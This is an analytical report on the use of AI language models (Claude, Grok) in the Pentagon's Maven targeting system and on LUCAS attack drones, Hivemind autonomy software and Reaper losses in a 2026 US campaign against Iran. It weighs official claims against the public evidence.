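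The military has been moving to other models. In September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If they met that deadline, Claude was used during the heavy bombing and the summer's fighting but is not being used in the present blockade.

### The sworn declaration about Grok

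The main evidence about Grok comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. On 14 April the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and MZX Tech, arguing that they needed Clean Air Act permits for 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's data centres. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, xAI says the turbines are temporary mobile units that don't need permits, and the state regulator agrees.

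On 15 June, the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), which asked the judge to dismiss the case. To support its argument that the suit endangered national security, the department attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

The Debrief quotes Stanley crediting "MSS frontier workflows" with allowing US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. He offered this example "to further illustrate the uses of the Grok Gov Model", the version of Grok that xAI supplies to the government, and said it demonstrated a "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok had made possible.

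MSS is the Maven Smart System. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most advanced general AI models, so "frontier workflows" presumably means tasks in Maven that use such a model. Stanley did not write that the model was Grok. His sentence would be literally true but misleading if Claude had done the work in the spring and Grok had taken over the same tasks by June.

The Justice Department's lawyers removed that ambiguity in their memorandum to the judge, where they wrote that "Grok (through the Department's Maven Smart Systems)" had enabled the strikes. They replaced Stanley's phrase "MSS frontier workflows" with Grok and quoted the rest of the sentence almost unchanged.

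Journalists described Grok's role differently. AFP attributed the 2,000 targets to Maven and reported the praise for Grok separately. Air Force Times wrote that US forces had used Grok to help deploy the munitions, but noted that Stanley did not explain how operators used it in combat. Ynetnews ran the headline *Pentagon used Musk’s Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran*, though the quoted parts of the declaration do not support the claim that Grok fired anything.

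AFP's reading is closest to what Stanley wrote, but he clearly wanted the judge to connect Grok with the strikes, since the sentence would otherwise be irrelevant to a declaration about xAI's power supply.

### Was Grok ready in time?

Stanley did not say which 96 hours he meant. Air Force Times takes them to be the first four days of the war, from 28 February to 4 March. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the *Washington Post* report reprinted in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). A four-day total of 2,000 would leave another 1,000 for the next three days, or about 330 a day. That is close to the average for the rest of the 38-day campaign, when US forces struck the remaining 11,000 or so targets at about 320 a day. An average 96 hours in that later period would include only about 1,300 targets, so a later burst of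 2,000 is possible, but the opening days fit best.

Grok reached the classified networks in steps:

- 23 February: A defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for classified use. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused. Officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*.
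- 15 March: Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth why xAI was getting access despite concerns at several federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. Her letter is on the website of the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).
- 16 March: The technology site TechCrunch reported the Pentagon's position that it had "onboarded" Grok but that the model was "not yet being used" in a classified setting, according to Claw Times.
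- 15 June: Stanley declared under oath that Grok was at work in Maven.

If the Pentagon's March statement was accurate, Grok was still not in classified use 12 days after the first 96 hours of the war ended. The agreement was signed on 23 February, five days before the war began. That was very little time to install a new model on secret networks, connect it to Maven and train staff to rely on it, and Stanley wrote that initial certification takes "enormous resources".

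Grok could still have contributed. Stanley may have meant a later period, between mid-March and the ceasefire of 8 April, when the military could have switched it on. Or a few staff may have been trying Grok out before the Pentagon counted it as in use. The March statement is also second-hand, from a small website's account of the TechCrunch article. But Claude was probably the language model in Maven during those four days, and Grok probably had little or nothing to do with the 2,000 targets. This is the simplest explanation, and it fits all the dates.

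On 14 May, a month before the declaration, Stanley told the House that Maven and the War Data Platform, a Pentagon data system, had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. He mentioned neither Grok nor Claude, so his testimony does not corroborate Grok's use. He may have preferred not to name suppliers, especially one that the government was fighting in court.

### How far to trust the declaration

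The declaration is strong evidence that Grok was in Maven by June, because a false statement under oath could have cost Stanley dearly.

Stanley's account of the 2,000 targets is harder to rely on, because he was writing to protect xAI's electricity supply and had every reason to present Grok as indispensable. Nobody was likely to test his account, since the Justice Department argued that a judge has "no adjudicatory role" when the government is entitled to dismiss a case, and that the court should not review the government's reasons. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, called the security argument "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy corporations like xAI".

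The security argument was mainly about later versions of Grok. According to Air Force Times, Stanley warned that xAI would lose capacity to train and develop them without the power plant. That concern could be reasonable even if Grok had played no part in the war, and the example from Iran makes it more dramatic but does little to support it.

The figure would be a poor measure of AI's effect even if the claim named the right model. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is a fast pace, about one every three minutes, but it depends on how many aircraft, ships and missiles were within range and how many targets the intelligence staff had prepared beforehand. US planners had studied Iranian air bases and missile sites for years. In the first four days they were probably working mostly from prewar lists, which is when a tool for finding and sorting new targets helps least. To show "greatly increased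 operational efficiency", Stanley would have needed a comparison, such as staff hours per target with and without the model, but he gave none in that sentence.

### The other tasks that Stanley named

Stanley wrote that Maven's users have access to Grok for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Readiness means whether units have the people, training and working equipment they need. He also listed report writing, logistics forecasts and red-teaming, in which a model plays the enemy or a critic and looks for weaknesses in a plan. He did not link any of these tasks to a particular operation in Iran.

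Red-teaming may be the planning task best suited to a language model, because mistakes in it do little harm. If Grok lists ten ways Iran might respond to a blockade and eight are implausible, a planner loses a few minutes and may gain two ideas. Mistakes do more harm in target descriptions, where they can kill people, and in logistics forecasts, where they can leave a squadron short of parts.

According to the declaration, Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. A token is a word or part of a word, and Stanley put the total at roughly 1.5 billion words, or up to six million pages.

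Most of the six million pages a day are probably material that the software feeds into the models. In May, Stanley told the House that Maven had over 50,000 users. Divided among them, two billion tokens a day come to 40,000 each, or about 120 pages, and hardly anyone reads that much. The total can also count the same pages many times. In a simple system, an officer who asks ten questions about a 100-page file generates 1,000 pages of use, because the model processes the file again for each question.

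The figure is good evidence that staff were routinely using language models in Maven by June. It does not show how much of the work went to Grok, how often the models' answers were right, or how much staff used any model in March.

### Other language models

The military also had OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on its unclassified systems before the war, Axios reported. OpenAI and the Pentagon announced an agreement for classified networks the same day the Pentagon announced Anthropic's designation, according to a March statement from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. DW reports that the companies' products would be for "lawful operational use" by the Pentagon.

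The May agreements came three weeks after the main campaign ended, so they could not have affected it. US forces could in principle have used OpenAI's models in March under its earlier agreement, though according to the Pentagon, Grok was still not in use three weeks after xAI's deal. Stanley wrote in June that four proprietary models could support national security work and that three suppliers were equipped to serve the Secret and Top Secret networks. Central Command may have had a choice of models by the time fighting resumed in July. No named official appears to have confirmed that it used any except Claude and Grok against Iran.

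## LUCAS one-way attack drones

US forces attacked Iran with the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, on the first day of the war. LUCAS is a small, propeller-driven one-way attack drone copied from Iran's best-known drone. The drones that flew in the spring probably had an ordinary autopilot and no AI, although officials have described LUCAS as autonomous. The Pentagon first announced AI software for LUCAS in May 2026, after the main campaign had ended.

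### A copy of the Shahed-136

The Arizona company SpektreWorks builds LUCAS, modelled on the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that Russia has fired at Ukraine by the thousand. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for new technologies, told the defence news site The War Zone (TWZ) that the United States obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in early 2024 (Altman 2026, *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*). He said his office argued for a cheap American version, an effort he recalled as involving tens of millions of dollars, and eventually persuaded the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks. SpektreWorks first showed LUCAS in public in July 2025.

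SpektreWorks has not published detailed specifications for LUCAS. Most of the available figures are for the FLM 136, a practice target the company built to resemble a Shahed, and LUCAS is probably an armed version of it, according to Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*. The FLM 136 is about ten feet long, weighs up to 180 pounds and cruises at 85 mph on a small piston engine. It can carry 40 pounds. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, cites an estimate that this is enough for roughly twice the explosive yield of a Hellfire, the missile American drones and helicopters commonly fire. The Shahed is much larger, with a 110-pound warhead and a take-off weight of 440 pounds, according to The Aviationist (2026).

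Sources give the range of LUCAS as between 350 nautical miles (about 400 miles) and 500 miles. Both figures may describe the same aircraft. Parsch lists an endurance of six hours, which comes to 510 miles at cruising speed, and the lower figure may allow for wind and detours. By either figure, LUCAS has at most half the range of a Shahed.

A LUCAS drone usually costs $35,000. DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’* gives a range of $10,000 to $55,000 for the LUCAS family, which includes several versions.

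### One mission, step by step

Central Command has not described an individual LUCAS mission, but the drone's equipment and official statements show roughly how one would work:

1. Staff find a target and its coordinates, perhaps with Maven's help, and a commander approves the attack. People decide this step.
2. Planners choose a route, for example around known air-defence sites, and load it into the autopilot. People decide this too, though software may suggest the route.
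3. A crew launches the drone from a catapult, a vehicle or a rocket-assisted launcher. The ones fired at Iran took off from the ground, according to TWZ's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*. A person decides when to launch.
4. The autopilot flies the route. Nobody needs to decide anything.
5. If the drone has a satellite terminal, an operator can follow its progress and send it somewhere else. A person decides, but only while the link works.
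6. The drone dives at the coordinates and explodes on impact. The autopilot carries out the decision from the first step, unless an operator intervenes over the link.

A LUCAS takes almost five hours to reach a target 400 miles away. A Tomahawk cruise missile, at about 550 mph, covers the same distance in about 45 minutes. If the LUCAS has no satellite link, the last human decision comes hours before the explosion. By then, a mobile missile launcher may have moved, and a building that was empty at launch may have people in it.

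The link reduces both problems. Kyiv Post's *US Deploys LUCAS Drone That Looks Like Copy of Iran’s Shahed-136* explains that a satellite connection and an onboard camera let an operator watch live video and adjust the drone's course throughout the flight. Pentagon photographs from before the war show what appears to be a camera on the nose, but only some of the drones have a satellite terminal. It is not publicly known how many of the drones fired at Iran carried a terminal.

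### From a test range to Iran and Iraq

On 3 December 2025, Central Command announced a new unit, Task Force Scorpion Strike, which already had a squadron of LUCAS drones in the Middle East. An unnamed US official said the unit had about two dozen troops. The Navy test-fired a LUCAS from the warship USS Santa Barbara in the Persian Gulf two weeks later.

On the day the task force was announced, Schauer (2025) wrote in *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* that testers in Arizona were flying the drone with inert payloads and that nobody had yet built its intended warhead. Less than three months later, the task force was firing armed drones at Iran. Either the intended warhead was ready by then or the task force used a substitute.

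Central Command confirmed the drone's first combat use on 28 February, the day it happened. It listed the targets of the whole operation, which included command posts of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, air defences, airfields, and launch sites for missiles and drones, but did not say which of these LUCAS attacked. When TWZ asked Cooper what kinds of targets the drones had struck, he answered "Good ones". Army Recognition, drawing on open sources, reports that the drones mainly attacked fixed targets, the kind that a slow drone with a simple autopilot can hit.

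Slightly more public evidence comes from Iraq. The Aviationist reported that videos that emerged by mid-March showed LUCAS drones striking Iranian-backed militias there, including a position in Nineveh province. These attacks suggest that the military had drones to spare for less important targets than those in Iran, or that it wanted to use them where air defences were weak.

Iraqis also recovered a LUCAS that had come down almost undamaged. In a video from early March, the satellite terminal hangs from the drone by a cable. The drone had evidently failed to reach its target or to explode, perhaps because of an engine fault or jamming. One failure is too little evidence to judge how often the drones worked. The recovered drone gives some support to the view that the military used satellite links in combat, and it may have given Iran a chance to study the terminal, though Iran had little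 to learn from the airframe.

The drones may have flown again in the summer. In mid-July, a week after the ceasefire collapsed, Iran claimed to have shot down a LUCAS near the port of Bandar Abbas.

### "Countless" drones or dozens

Capt. Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, refused to tell DefenseScoop how many drones the military had fired or still had. Cooper said in a video message that US forces had launched "countless one-way attack drones". Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, wrote that US forces used "a large number" in the opening salvos.

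Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a much smaller figure in March. "They're in the dozens," he said of the drones in DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*, adding that production was not yet at full rate and "we shipped what we had". It is not quite clear whether he meant all the drones built so far or only those left after more than two weeks of war. But his office had developed LUCAS, so he was in a good position to know, and he had no obvious reason to understate the number.

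Fifty drones over one air base in one night would be "a large number" and still only dozens, so those accounts can be reconciled, but "countless" is harder to defend.

The stock may have grown by the summer. DefenseScoop noted that senior military leaders had hinted at many more drones for later attacks, and SpektreWorks received a $30 million contract in the 2025 fiscal year. At $35,000 per drone, that would pay for about 850 if all the money went on drones, but a new production line also needs tools, parts and staff.

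If the task force fired 100 drones in the main campaign and each destroyed a separate target, LUCAS accounted for less than 1 percent of the more than 13,000 targets that US forces struck. Its share could have been higher at the start. Cooper said that US forces had hit about 2,000 targets with some 2,000 munitions in the first four days, according to The Jerusalem Post, so 100 drones would have been 5 percent of that total. (His count also makes it almost certain that the 96 hours in Stanley's sworn declaration about Grok were the first four days of the war.)

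### How much AI the wartime drones carried

Official descriptions make LUCAS sound more advanced than it probably was. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) says the drones are "designed to operate autonomously". A US official told TWZ in the same month that the design allowed for "autonomous coordination" and swarm tactics, in which drones work as a group. Both statements describe the design, and neither identifies any onboard software.

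A drone that follows preloaded coordinates for five hours is autonomous only in the everyday sense and needs no AI. Kahn's remark to NPR about drones "traveling to a location by themselves" fits this kind of flight. She had worked at the Pentagon on policies to get tools such as LUCAS to troops, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The clearest evidence about the software comes from Newdick, who wrote in May that LUCAS drones "without AI pilots" had flown in the war. Schauer's report from the test range supports this. In December Col. Nicholas Law, who directs experiments for Michael's office, indicated that testers had not yet started on automated target recognition, software that identifies a target in a camera's picture. They would have had less than three months to develop, test and install it before the first strikes.

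Engineers may have tested more advanced software on a few drones without announcing it. But the Pentagon would have had less reason to hire a company to make LUCAS drones cooperate if the drones had already done so over Iran. Maven's AI may have helped pick their targets, but it could do the same for a Tomahawk missile, so this would not show that the drones themselves used AI.

### What Hivemind would add

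The American company Shield AI (2026) announced on 19 May 2026 that the Pentagon had chosen its Hivemind software as the "AI pilot" for LUCAS. The work is part of a pilot program for drone swarms, according to Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* (2026).

Brandon Tseng, the company's president, compared the method to that of self-driving cars. Sensors on the drone scan its surroundings, a graphics processor computes its next move, and the software steers the drone. This cycle repeats throughout the flight, so the route can change at any point.

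Suppose ten drones are heading for ten hangars at an air base, and an air-defence battery that the planners did not know about shoots down two of them. With ordinary autopilots, the other eight keep to their routes past the battery, and the hangars assigned to the two lost drones survive. With Hivemind, as Shield AI describes it, the remaining drones would fly around the battery and could reassign the hangars among themselves so that the two left standing are the least important.

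Hivemind would also let the drones fly without GPS. Jamming is likely to be heaviest around the most valuable targets, where an autopilot that relies on satellite navigation may lose track of its position. Software can instead navigate by comparing a camera's view of the ground with stored images. Shield AI does not say which method it would use on LUCAS.

One operator would direct the whole group. Newdick points out that only a few of the drones would need satellite terminals, because those few could relay messages to the others by radio. That would save money, but if the defenders shot down the drones carrying terminals, the operator would lose contact with the rest.

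Shield AI says that Hivemind lets drones "sense, decide, and act independently" and also that people remain in control of strike decisions. Tseng reconciled the two claims by comparing LUCAS to a cruise missile: a person decides to launch it, and the AI then makes sure "that that decision gets fulfilled". On that reading, the human decision can still come hours before impact, as it does with an ordinary autopilot, but the software may change what happens in between. The operator has still chosen every target if the software only reassigns hangars from a list that the operator approved. But if it can add a hangar outside that list that it detects on the way, the drone is selecting targets itself and would come much closer to an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

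Shield AI planned a demonstration for autumn 2026 in which one operator would command a swarm of ten or more LUCAS drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program*. Tseng hoped to begin test flights in July. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the demonstration took place or was cancelled. The military may have held it privately, or it may be delayed.

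In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown several Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation for the first time. These are uncrewed jets that the Air Force is developing to accompany its fighters. The flight is good evidence that the software can coordinate a group of aircraft, but the result may not carry over to LUCAS because a $35,000 drone has less room and budget for sensors and processors than a jet.

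### The cost per target

Cheap drones save money only if enough of them hit their targets. If each $35,000 drone has a probability *p* of destroying its target, an attacker needs an average of 1/*p* drones per target, which cost $35,000/*p*. If *p* is 10 percent, for example, destroying a target takes ten drones and $350,000 on average.

Tseng said that a cheap drone is "no longer that cheap" if it takes 10 or 20 to destroy a target. The following table gives the cost at those numbers, with and without a satellite link:

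| Drones per target | Drone only ($35,000) | Drone and satellite link ($60,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| 20 | $700,000 | $1.2 million |

The price of the drones' Starlink connection is disputed. Reuters reported in May that SpaceX had raised its monthly fee per terminal from $5,000 to $25,000 after the war began, and the military would pay at least one month's fee for a drone that flies once. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* (2026) summarizes the report and quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who called its claims "not based in reality".

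A Tomahawk costs between $2 million and $2.5 million. Even at 20 drones per target, LUCAS costs about a third as much, or roughly half with the satellite link. Without the link, an attack would need more than 57 to 71 drones to cost more than one Tomahawk. LUCAS therefore did not need AI to compete with a Tomahawk on price, although Tseng's remark is a good sales argument for Hivemind.

The comparison holds only for targets that 40 pounds of explosive can destroy, such as a radar antenna or a parked aircraft. A Tomahawk's warhead is in the 1,000-pound class, about 25 times as heavy. Delivering the same weight with LUCAS costs $875,000 if all 25 drones arrive. If only one in ten arrives, it costs $8.75 million, enough to buy at least three Tomahawks. Assuming every Tomahawk gets through, LUCAS is cheaper per pound of explosive delivered only if more than about 35 to 44 percent of the drones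 do. Even 25 small explosions may not collapse a bunker that one large warhead would.

Horowitz accepts the point about size. He told Altman that LUCAS is "not a replacement" for the Tomahawk and that the military needs both. He also suggested that the cost of 400 Tomahawks would buy 46,000 LUCAS drones, which implies a missile price of about $4 million. At the prices above, 400 Tomahawks would cost as much as 23,000 to 29,000 drones.

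Central Command has not published a hit rate for Iran, so it is unknown which row of the table applies there. Tseng, whose company sells Hivemind, said it had raised the success of one-way attack drones in Ukraine from one in ten to "10 out of 10 in terms of what we're seeing". He did not say how many flights he was counting, what the targets were or whether anyone outside the company had checked. If he meant ten flights, the result would be less impressive than it sounds, since a drone that hits 74 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of ten hits in a row. Some of the drones in Ukraine also fly only about 62 miles, which gives defenders much less time to shoot them down than a flight across the Gulf.

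When a force has only dozens of drones, their hit rate matters more than their cost. Sixty drones could destroy 60 targets if each one hit, but only three if each target took 20.

### Was LUCAS "indispensable"?

At a press conference in Tampa on 5 March, six days into the war, a TWZ reporter asked Cooper how effective the LUCAS drones had been and how much they had helped to preserve stocks of more expensive weapons. "LUCAS, indispensable," he replied, according to *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As "Indispensable" By U.S. Admiral* (Altman, 2026). He gave no figures for launches, hits or missiles saved, and Central Command does not appear to have published any since.

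Cooper's opinion deserves some weight because he knew results that outsiders do not. But his command had created the task force three months earlier and had an interest in its success. Michael, whose office had developed the drone, was milder two weeks later, calling LUCAS "a useful tool in the arsenal".

Taken literally, "indispensable" means that the campaign would have failed or suffered badly without the drones. The numbers make that implausible. Firing 50 Tomahawks instead of 50 drones would have cost about $100 million more and used up missiles that are slow to replace. Those are real drawbacks, but US forces were already firing Tomahawks in the same strikes. When asked about reports of 21, an official told Defense One (2026) that the true number was "way more".

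The drones could have mattered more than their hits suggest if they drew fire away from other weapons. Horowitz described LUCAS as accurate but "pretty easy to shoot down", and proposed using it to exhaust or mislead air defences so that better weapons could get through. An Iranian battery that fires two missiles at a $35,000 drone has two fewer for the bomber behind it, and has revealed its position by using its radar. To show that this happened, Central Command would have to release when and where Iranian batteries fired at LUCAS drones, and the routes of the aircraft that followed. Even then, the benefit would come from using cheap drones as decoys, which militaries have done for decades without AI.

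### What the Pentagon has ordered since

By 17 March the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce LUCAS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). The government owns the design, so it can hire several manufacturers at once. Schauer compares this to the Liberty ships of the Second World War, cargo ships that many American shipyards built to the same design.

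In November the Pentagon gave Machina Labs, a robotics company, a $9 million contract to prove that its machines could build the drones at remote sites (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). The company will develop a metal airframe for a LUCAS-class drone (Singsit, 2026, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones*). A factory in a shipping container near the front could replace drones within days if engines, electronics and warheads also reach it.

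Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $55 billion on drones and autonomy in the 2027 fiscal year. LUCAS is one of many systems that would compete for the money.

The Army is working out how its own units might fire LUCAS drones at warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe, according to *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). A drone would take about four hours to reach a ship 300 nautical miles away, and a ship moving at 20 knots would travel 80 nautical miles in that time. An autopilot with fixed coordinates would miss, so the drone would need either an operator with a working satellite link and a recent position for the ship, or software that can search for the ship and recognize it.

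## Reaper aircraft and uncrewed boats

Unlike a LUCAS drone, which flies itself to its target, an MQ-9 Reaper has a pilot, who sits in a control station that may be thousands of miles away. According to the Air Force's chief of staff, Reapers made more strikes on Iran than any other type of American aircraft. By August the military had lost at least 45 of them. Central Command also confirmed patrols by one type of uncrewed boat and announced that underwater drones would look for mines.

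### How a crew flies a Reaper

Two people operate the Reaper. The pilot flies it and releases its weapons, and a sensor operator aims its cameras and laser. A crew near the runway traditionally handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a second crew flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The satellite link adds a delay of a second or more, which matters much more just above a runway than at altitude.

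To attack a parked missile launcher with a Hellfire missile, the sensor operator centres the camera on it and, once the crew has permission to strike, points the laser at it. The pilot fires, and the missile homes in on the reflected laser light. The operator has to hold the laser on the launcher until impact. If a bus pulls up beside the launcher, the operator can still steer the missile into an empty field by moving the laser. People therefore control the attack until its last seconds, while for a LUCAS the final human decision may come hours earlier. The Reaper also carries satellite-guided bombs, which the crew cannot redirect this way because they fly to fixed coordinates.

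Automation does part of the flying. An autopilot holds the aircraft's height, speed and heading, or circles one spot for hours. A video tracker keeps the camera on a moving vehicle by matching each frame with the one before. Some Reapers can take off and land automatically. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a route that the crew loaded in advance, which gives the crew time to reconnect. None of these functions requires modern AI or picks a target.

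An unnamed official told the *Washington Post* that some of the lost Reapers crashed after their communications link to the crew failed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), a reprint of the *Post*'s report. The official did not say how many, or why the aircraft had not flown home on their preloaded routes. An aircraft with a capable AI pilot on board would not need the link to stay in the air.

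On the ground, AI bots sent threat warnings to some Reaper crews, and the AI tools that sorted the aircraft's video probably helped them too. A person still had to fire the Reapers' weapons, but it is unknown whether any of the aircraft carried software that recognizes targets, because Central Command has declined to discuss their specific roles.

### Watching, finding launchers and striking

A Reaper can fly for more than 27 hours and carry up to 3,850 pounds of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*. Its radar can produce images through smoke and dust, and other equipment picks up electronic signals. These features make it well suited to finding mobile missile launchers, which may stay hidden for hours and then appear for only a few minutes.

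At the height of the bombing, about a dozen Reapers were circling over Iran at a time, people familiar with the operations told the magazine. Their crews looked for what the military calls dynamic targets, such as launchers and aircraft that planners had not listed in advance. When a crew found one, it could fire a missile or call in another aircraft. Some videos that Central Command released show what appears to be a Reaper pointing its laser at a target while another aircraft drops the bomb.

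Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told a House committee on 20 May that the Reaper was perhaps the campaign's "most valuable player". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* quotes him as saying that "no other platform is even close" in the number of strikes, though he would not give the number. His praise is somewhat more credible because he is a former fighter pilot and his service had been planning to retire the Reaper, but the Air Force was also about to ask Congress for money to buy more.

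Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the roughly 13,000 targets were dynamic. This is the best available figure for how much dynamic targeting there was, but it is not a count of Reaper strikes, because he did not say which aircraft hit those targets.

In April, Reapers guarded an airman whose F-15E fighter Iran had shot down. The magazine reported that the crews struck Iranian "military-aged males" who came within three kilometres of him and whom they believed to be a threat. The decisions to strike depended on human judgement, but human control did not by itself ensure that they were careful. Age, sex and distance are weak evidence of hostile intent, although the crews may have had other information.

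### 81 aircraft, 49 of them drones

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) is the fullest public list of losses. Its 13 May edition counted 42 US aircraft lost or damaged, including 25 drones, according to *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (Scanlon, 2026). An update of 5 October raised the total to 81, including 49 drones.

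| Aircraft | 13 May | 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper drone | 24 | 45 |
| MQ-1 armed drone | 0 | 3 |
| MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone | 1 | 1 |
| F-15E fighter | 4 | 12 |
| F-35A fighter | 1 | 1 |
| A-10 ground-attack aircraft | 1 | 2 |
| KC-135 refuelling aircraft | 7 | 7 |
| E-3 radar aircraft | 1 | 1 |
| MC-130J special operations aircraft | 2 | 2 |
| Helicopters | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 81 |

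Drones make up about 60 percent of both totals, but every drone on the October list was lost, while many of the crewed aircraft were only damaged. Eight of the 12 F-15Es, for example, suffered light damage in an Iranian strike on a Jordanian air base in September and returned to service. The list includes 14 crewed aircraft that crashed or were destroyed, or 15 if the E-3, which took a direct hit, is beyond repair. By that count, drones make up more than three quarters of the aircraft destroyed.

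Iran caused only some of the losses. A Kuwaiti fighter shot down three of the F-15Es by mistake, the Triton crashed in an accident, and US forces destroyed the two MC-130Js and four of the helicopters during rescue operations. LUCAS drones are not on the list, presumably because they are designed to destroy themselves.

The count is probably too low. According to Nieberg's *81 US military fighters, helicopters, and drones have been lost or damaged* (2026), the researchers relied on news reports and official statements, and the Pentagon did not answer their questions. By 10 April, a month before the first of these two editions, TWZ's *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized* (2026) had counted 39 aircraft lost and ten damaged. The figure of 45 Reapers also dates from 13 August, when officials told the *Post* that the military had lost "at least" that many, so it excludes any lost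 later.

### Slow drones against air defences

The Reaper is designed for places with little air defence and has a top speed of about 300 mph, compared with 1,200 to 1,900 mph for a fighter, according to WDEF's *U.S. military has lost 2 more MQ-9 Reaper drones*. Iran has heat-seeking missiles, whose sensors, unlike radar, send out no signal that could warn the target, so the threat-warning bots would have helped less against them.

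The military had lost 11 Reapers by 9 March, 24 by 9 April and at least 45 by mid-August. The loss rate dropped from about one a day in the first ten days of the war to fewer than one every two days over the following month. The warning bots came into use during that month, but the bombing of Iranian air defences may explain the drop just as well.

The military has not published the number of Reaper flights, so the loss rate per flight is unknown, but the rate per day of flying can be roughly estimated. The Air Force had a dozen Reapers over Iran at a time. If it kept up that number around the clock for the 38 days of heavy bombing, the aircraft flew for a total of 456 days, and the 24 losses come to one for every 19 days of flying. The true rate in the air was somewhat lower, because Iran destroyed some Reapers on the ground.

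The Reaper losses do not prove that a crewed aircraft would have done better. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who has flown F-16s and Reapers, asked how often the drones circled within range of Iranian missiles compared with crewed aircraft. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that any aircraft that loiters over a target area looking for launchers is very vulnerable. Commanders send Reapers to such places because nobody is on board, so some of the losses reflect the commanders' choices as well as the drone's weaknesses.

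The losses have still greatly reduced the fleet. The Air Force had 165 Reapers before the war, by the *Post*'s count, and about 135 in May. If it lost 45 and replaced none, it had 120 left by August.

### What it is worth to have no crew aboard

When Iran shoots down a Reaper, there is no pilot for US forces to rescue or Iran to capture. By contrast, after Iran shot down an F-15E on 3 April, US forces had to search for its two airmen. They rescued both, but enemy fire brought down an A-10 and damaged a helicopter during the search, and US forces destroyed two of their own MC-130Js. They also destroyed four of their own small helicopters "during rescue operations". If that was part of the same effort, as seems likely, the loss of one fighter led to the loss of seven more aircraft.

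Crew safety is the best-supported benefit of any uncrewed system in the war. It comes from the data link, which lets the crew control the system from somewhere safe, and owes almost nothing to AI. Scanlon noted that the only deaths among the losses in the May tally were the six crew members of a refuelling aircraft that crashed in Iraq.

The Reaper losses were expensive, however. The Air Force puts the cost of a Reaper at $30 million to $50 million with its sensors and weapons, so 45 of them cost between $1.35 billion and $2.25 billion. The aircraft alone cost about $16 million in the last contract. Maj. Gen. Christopher Niemi told senators in May that the sensors make the Reaper expensive, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). He wants a successor with removable sensors, so that crews can leave the expensive ones behind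 on dangerous flights.

Novelly (2026), in *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran*, reported that in September the Air Force sped up its plans for such an aircraft, with an airframe that would cost $10 million before sensors. The saving depends on how well a crew can find launchers with the cheaper equipment. Niemi said the search for a successor would follow the example of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which required autonomous operation from the start. The Reaper's successor may therefore have an AI pilot, which the current aircraft lacks.

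### GARC patrol boats

On 26 March Central Command confirmed that it was using an uncrewed speedboat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), on patrols to support the campaign. The Maryland company BlackSea builds the boat, which is about five metres long. The United States had not previously confirmed using such vessels in an active conflict, according to *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026).

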